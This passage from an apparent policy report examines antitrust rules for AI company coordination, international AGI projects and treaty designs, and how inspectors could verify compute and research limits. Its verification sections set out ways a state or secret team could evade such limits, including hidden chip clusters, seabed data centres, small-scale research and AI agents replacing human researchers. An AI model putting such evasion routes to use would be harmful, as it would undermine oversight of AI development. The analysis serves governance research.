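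A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would do something similar for AI. Kitson reports that it provides a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and that it was said to be part of a defence bill. It would reduce the companies' legal risk in exchanges like those already taking place in the Frontier Model Forum, but as Kitson describes it, it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

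Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred such guidance to an exemption, and one asked for prompt answers. An answer that takes a year would be of little use to a developer that plans to release a model in three months.

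The officials' position is well supported on sharing information about threats and on joint testing, but it is less convincing as a reply to Amodei, who asked for more than that. Kanter's view that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products assumes that each company can remain careful even if its competitors don't, and Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that it doubts this. But that doubt doesn't show that the companies should set the limits themselves. One expert who rejects an exemption thinks the government should instead regulate frontier models before release, because the major developers have already shown that their incentives don't lead them to act safely.

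### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that it would help Anthropic by holding back its competitors. Ferguson calls such a barrier a "moat." If an outside audit cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%.

An article in The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and questions the choice of evaluators. The non-profit METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no money from AI companies. But the article says one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a reason to want evaluators from several organisations, but they aren't evidence that METR got anything wrong, and the company it investigated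 was Anthropic's rival.

Smaller developers already had a similar complaint before the essay. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the resulting framework private and that smaller companies were unhappy about it. The secrecy puts start-ups at a disadvantage because they can't prepare for rules that only their largest competitors have read.

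Supporters of safety rules can answer that the rules don't have to apply to everyone. The regulation Amodei favours is for frontier developers, and a law can exempt any company whose models stay below a set level of compute or capability. A start-up with revenue of $20 million can't normally afford to train a frontier model. Such an exemption answers the objection about the cost of audits fairly well, as long as the threshold rises when ordinary models become more capable. It works less well for an open-weight developer that has reached the frontier and gives its models away.

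Whether a slowdown protects the leader also depends on its form. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on a capability index and a smaller rival's scores 90. If neither may improve by more than 5 points a year, the leader can keep its 10-point lead for as long as the rule lasts. A rule that neither may go above 105 until better safeguards exist would let the rival catch up while the leader waits. A company could show that safety is its real motive for slowing down by accepting the second kind of limit, but this would help close the gap between the leading companies, and in several of the race models a close race is more dangerous.

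In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but thinks it is a mistake to leave the solution to the companies. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has too much at stake to be a good choice to set rules for his competitors, even if he is sincere. Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace the industry because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. He defends voluntary steps mainly by arguing that laws take too long.

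### Who stands outside

The White House Accord covers only American companies. The widest company agreement is the older and looser Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Each company sets its own levels, and nobody enforces them.

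| Developers | Country | First signatories in Seoul, 2024 | Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No | No |
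| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | China | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | China | No | No | No |

Most of the companies that release the strongest open-weight models are outside the accord. Suppose they trail by four months, the average lag Epoch AI measured. If the American companies agreed to stop improving their models for six months, the others would be ahead for the last two months, unless their progress depends on copying new American models.

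Amodei proposes keeping other developers behind while the leaders slow down, by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and stopping unauthorised distillation. Alberto thinks China is already so far behind that the West could pace development without losing its lead. But measures that protect the lead give Chinese developers less reason to join an agreement, because joining would mean promising to stay behind. The measures also do nothing about companies in friendly countries. Mistral, for example, can buy the chips and has signed neither the forum's agreement nor the accord.

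## International projects and binding agreements

A treaty could cover developers that refuse to join agreements between companies, because governments can force companies on their territory to comply. Governments could also pool money and researchers in a joint institution, as they have done in physics. Researchers have published detailed designs for both, but no government has adopted any of them.

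### Four designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would do research but not prohibit anything. It would have its own compute and engineers, and get access to models through agreements with their developers. Its staff would study how to test models, train them to be more reliable and monitor them in use. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, and other countries to join later.

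*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs), though work on specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them until it could prove them safe, and only then make them more capable.

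The philosopher William MacAskill thinks such a ban would stop helpful AI along with dangerous AI. His proposal for Forethought pairs prizes and purchase commitments for helpful systems with a narrow monopoly. The international project would control only very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at creating catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train other large models.

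A companion note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, proposes a project structured like Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill published both notes on 26 January 2026, according to his Forethought profile, *William MacAskill*.

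The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of training above 10^22. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips.

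| Design | Members | Joint research | What it forbids | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Governments, companies and non-profits | Making AI reliable and hard to misuse | Nothing | Members jointly, in unspecified shares |
| MAGIC | Any state that accepts the ban | Safer kinds of advanced AI | Training above 10^24 operations elsewhere | Member states |
| Forethought's project | Nine founders, with others invited | AGI, through contracted companies | Unapproved training above 10^27 operations | Countries and companies that buy shares |
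| Draft treaty | The United States and China first, then all others | Methods of verification | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Members of the governing council, at first the United States and China |

### The precedents of CERN and ITER

Ho and colleagues take CERN and ITER as models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, costs its members over a billion Swiss francs a year, split mainly according to national income. In 2012 its physicists found the Higgs boson with an accelerator that no single member would have built.

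ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is a less encouraging example. Its partners include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, and they contribute mostly by making parts. In 2006 they expected it to cost roughly €5 billion and to be switched on in about ten years. Cost estimates have since passed €20 billion, and research is due to start in 2034.

Rivals can evidently do science together for decades, but an AI project that ran 18 years late would be useless, because followers in this field catch up within months. Physicists also go to CERN because nobody else has such an accelerator, whereas AI companies have their own large data centres and would compete with a joint project for staff.

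### Staff and secrets

A safety project would have to hire from a small pool. If it took 100 of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at four frontier developers, those companies would lose 27% of theirs, and the world would have no more safety researchers than before. Ho and colleagues also think safety researchers may do better work close to the people who build the models. They suggest joint appointments, and hope the project's prestige and compute would attract people from outside the field, the only hires who would add to the total.

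MAGIC avoids this competition by making the same work illegal elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many separate groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure. MacAskill proposes contracting the work out to existing companies, so many researchers could keep their jobs, but the draft treaty would put capability researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and a similar programme could move some AI researchers into safety.

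A joint project could also give its members new capabilities, because researchers who study a developer's model closely may learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues reply that outsiders can design tests through the interface that customers use. Interpretability research needs a model's weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. Limiting access in these ways would protect most commercial secrets, but it would also keep some researchers away from the models they most need to understand.

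MAGIC has a less obvious version of the problem. If it found a way to get the same ability from a smaller, more predictable model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the project to vet its findings before sharing them, even with its own members. In MacAskill's design, members would share profits, while the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder only a part.

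### Why a leading country would join

The AI Safety Project would require little from a leading country except money, but its companies would have to open their models to outsiders. MAGIC would require far more, since that country would give up its lead in return for safety and an equal share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether that is politically feasible.

MacAskill proposes a better bargain for the United States, which would get 52% of the votes, half of the project's compute on its territory, and a more secure supply of chips and chipmaking equipment from the other founders. Those founders could also threaten to withhold the equipment if the United States refused.

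The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to settle ordinary matters alone and to block major decisions, which need two-thirds of the vote. The other founders would together hold 15%, and countries in good standing would get 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, including to companies, whose shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and votes were proportional to voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. In his summary, MacAskill prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty text omits that condition.

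The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto each, but little else besides protection from the danger of superintelligence. Its drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The treaty therefore depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could kill everyone, and its drafters wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough. Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI down suggests that the US government still isn't.

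### What inspectors can count

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, plus buildings, power and cooling. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A register could be used to track new chips from the factory to their owners.

Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images, in which cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre. Governments could also use intelligence reports and compulsory declarations.

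The difficulty of the search depends on the limit inspectors have to enforce. The table shows how long a hidden group of H100 chips running at half their top speed would take to reach each limit.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations (MAGIC and the draft treaty) | 10^27 operations (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 2,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 200,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

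To break the higher limit within months, a country would have to hide about 1% of the world's frontier chips, which would draw well over 100 megawatts. To break the lower one within two weeks, it would need only 2,000 chips and perhaps 3 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a site with 2,000 chips would be too small to be counted. The search becomes intractable as the limit falls, because there are more buildings to check and they look more ordinary.

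Forethought's limit is therefore much easier to verify by counting chips. But its rules would also require inspectors to judge what a model can do. MAGIC and the draft treaty avoid this by banning every run above their limit.

One proposed hiding place for a data centre is the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre there, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

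Once inspectors find a site, they have to check that its chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can prevent most of it. Inspectors can also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues think remote monitoring is still too easy to bypass, so inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off.

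### Research that leaves few traces

A limit on training erodes if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A model that needs C operations today would then need

C / 3^t

after t years. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could manage in 18 days. A single discovery can also save years at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training.

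But much of that research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone own twice that capacity without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

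Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

AI agents reduce the second advantage. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they saw no clear sign that existing models could substantially advance superintelligence just by running. But agents like those that fixed safety faults in Anthropic's 2026 experiment could also look for ways to train more capable models. A secret project might therefore need few human researchers, so inspectors who tracked people would miss most of its work.

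### What each check would miss

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support restrictions on research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI into layers, with some on the chips, some outside them and some that rely on people. The main proposals miss different things.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
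| Chip register | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before it began, and research on small clusters |
| Inspectors at declared sites | Forbidden training on known chips | Secret sites |
| Inspections at short notice | Activity at a suspected site | Sites nobody suspects, and files deleted in time |
| Interviews with researchers | Contradictions, and people willing to talk | Good liars, unknown researchers and AI agents |
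| Whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Very small or largely automated teams |
| Review of training code | New methods on monitored chips | Anything on hidden chips |

Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing large projects. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure, while one with five people has a 5% chance. Rewards and protection could raise those odds. Scher cites as a model the American financial regulator's programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

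The draft treaty's provision for short-notice inspections has a serious gap. The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. If an inspection were approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse such an inspection, yet no member has ever requested one. The United States and China would probably rely mostly on their own intelligence services, which the draft explicitly allows.

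Reviewing the code of large training runs is perhaps the best safeguard against a small secret team. Such a team could discover a better method on eight chips, but it would probably want a large monitored cluster to build a powerful model with that method. Inspectors there could notice the undeclared method. Code review fails if the team's government also has a large hidden cluster.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7%. But cameras, power meters and code reviews only work if inspectors know where the chips are, so a secret data centre would evade all three. Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well countries could verify a ban on research.

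### Concentrated power

A single institution with the world's most powerful AI could give whoever controls it enormous power. MacAskill lists this among his main doubts about whether an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies. His proposed safeguards include a switch that would let the leaders of each founding country shut down the project's data centres, and a rule against training an AI to be loyal to one country or person. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

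The draft treaty would centralise surveillance, although it creates no such AI. Governments would interview researchers, watch where they work and station auditors in some organisations. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. This risk is low for whistleblower channels and high for software that records everything a researcher does.

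Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and private companies would build it with little oversight. It is weaker against MacAskill's comparison with well-regulated companies, and it does not address the concerns of countries outside the council, whose researchers would be bound by rules that the United States and China could change without them.

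### Useful work

Critics also fear that limits would stop research that could cure diseases or make AI safer. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits. They would exempt work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, and let people keep using existing AI services. But their limit is so low that nobody could legally train another model at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations), even to study its safety.

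MacAskill's narrower ban would allow much more useful work if inspectors could apply it. That would be difficult because a model trained to write software for banks can also write software for AI experiments. He compares the rule with the law against fraud, which courts enforce even though no one can list every kind of fraud in advance. He also expects so few companies to train models above the limit that supervisors could work inside each one and test models repeatedly during training.

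Scher mentions a more mechanical rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The cap on code would make the model worse at ordinary programming, which many customers want. A low score also proves little, because testers can't yet establish the most a model can do. MacAskill's fraud comparison has a similar weakness, because a court can punish fraud after the event, but a model that can automate AI research may already have helped to build its successor by the time anyone notices.

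### Agreements without verification

Opponents of treaties often say that an agreement nobody can verify favours the less scrupulous party, since cheats continue after honest countries stop. The usual example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. Ho and colleagues expect fear of such cheating to make some states especially reluctant to sign an AI treaty.

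Verification doesn't have to be perfect to remove the advantage. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is higher than

G / (G + L)

If the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 91%. A government that expects superintelligence to make it invulnerable will think the gain is enormous and the penalty can't be enforced, so a treaty against superintelligence needs far better verification than most treaties do. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone sees no gain in cheating, so cheating is most likely from a country that doubts the danger. That country's optimism would then decide the outcome for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

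The complaint is also weaker when the honest party gives up little by complying. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so it wasn't giving up a programme it wanted while the Soviet Union cheated. Similarly, a government would give up little by promising to test models for dangerous abilities before release if it already wanted those tests for its own citizens' sake. But a government would be unwise to promise to forgo AI research that brings wealth and military power unless it had some way to check on its rivals.
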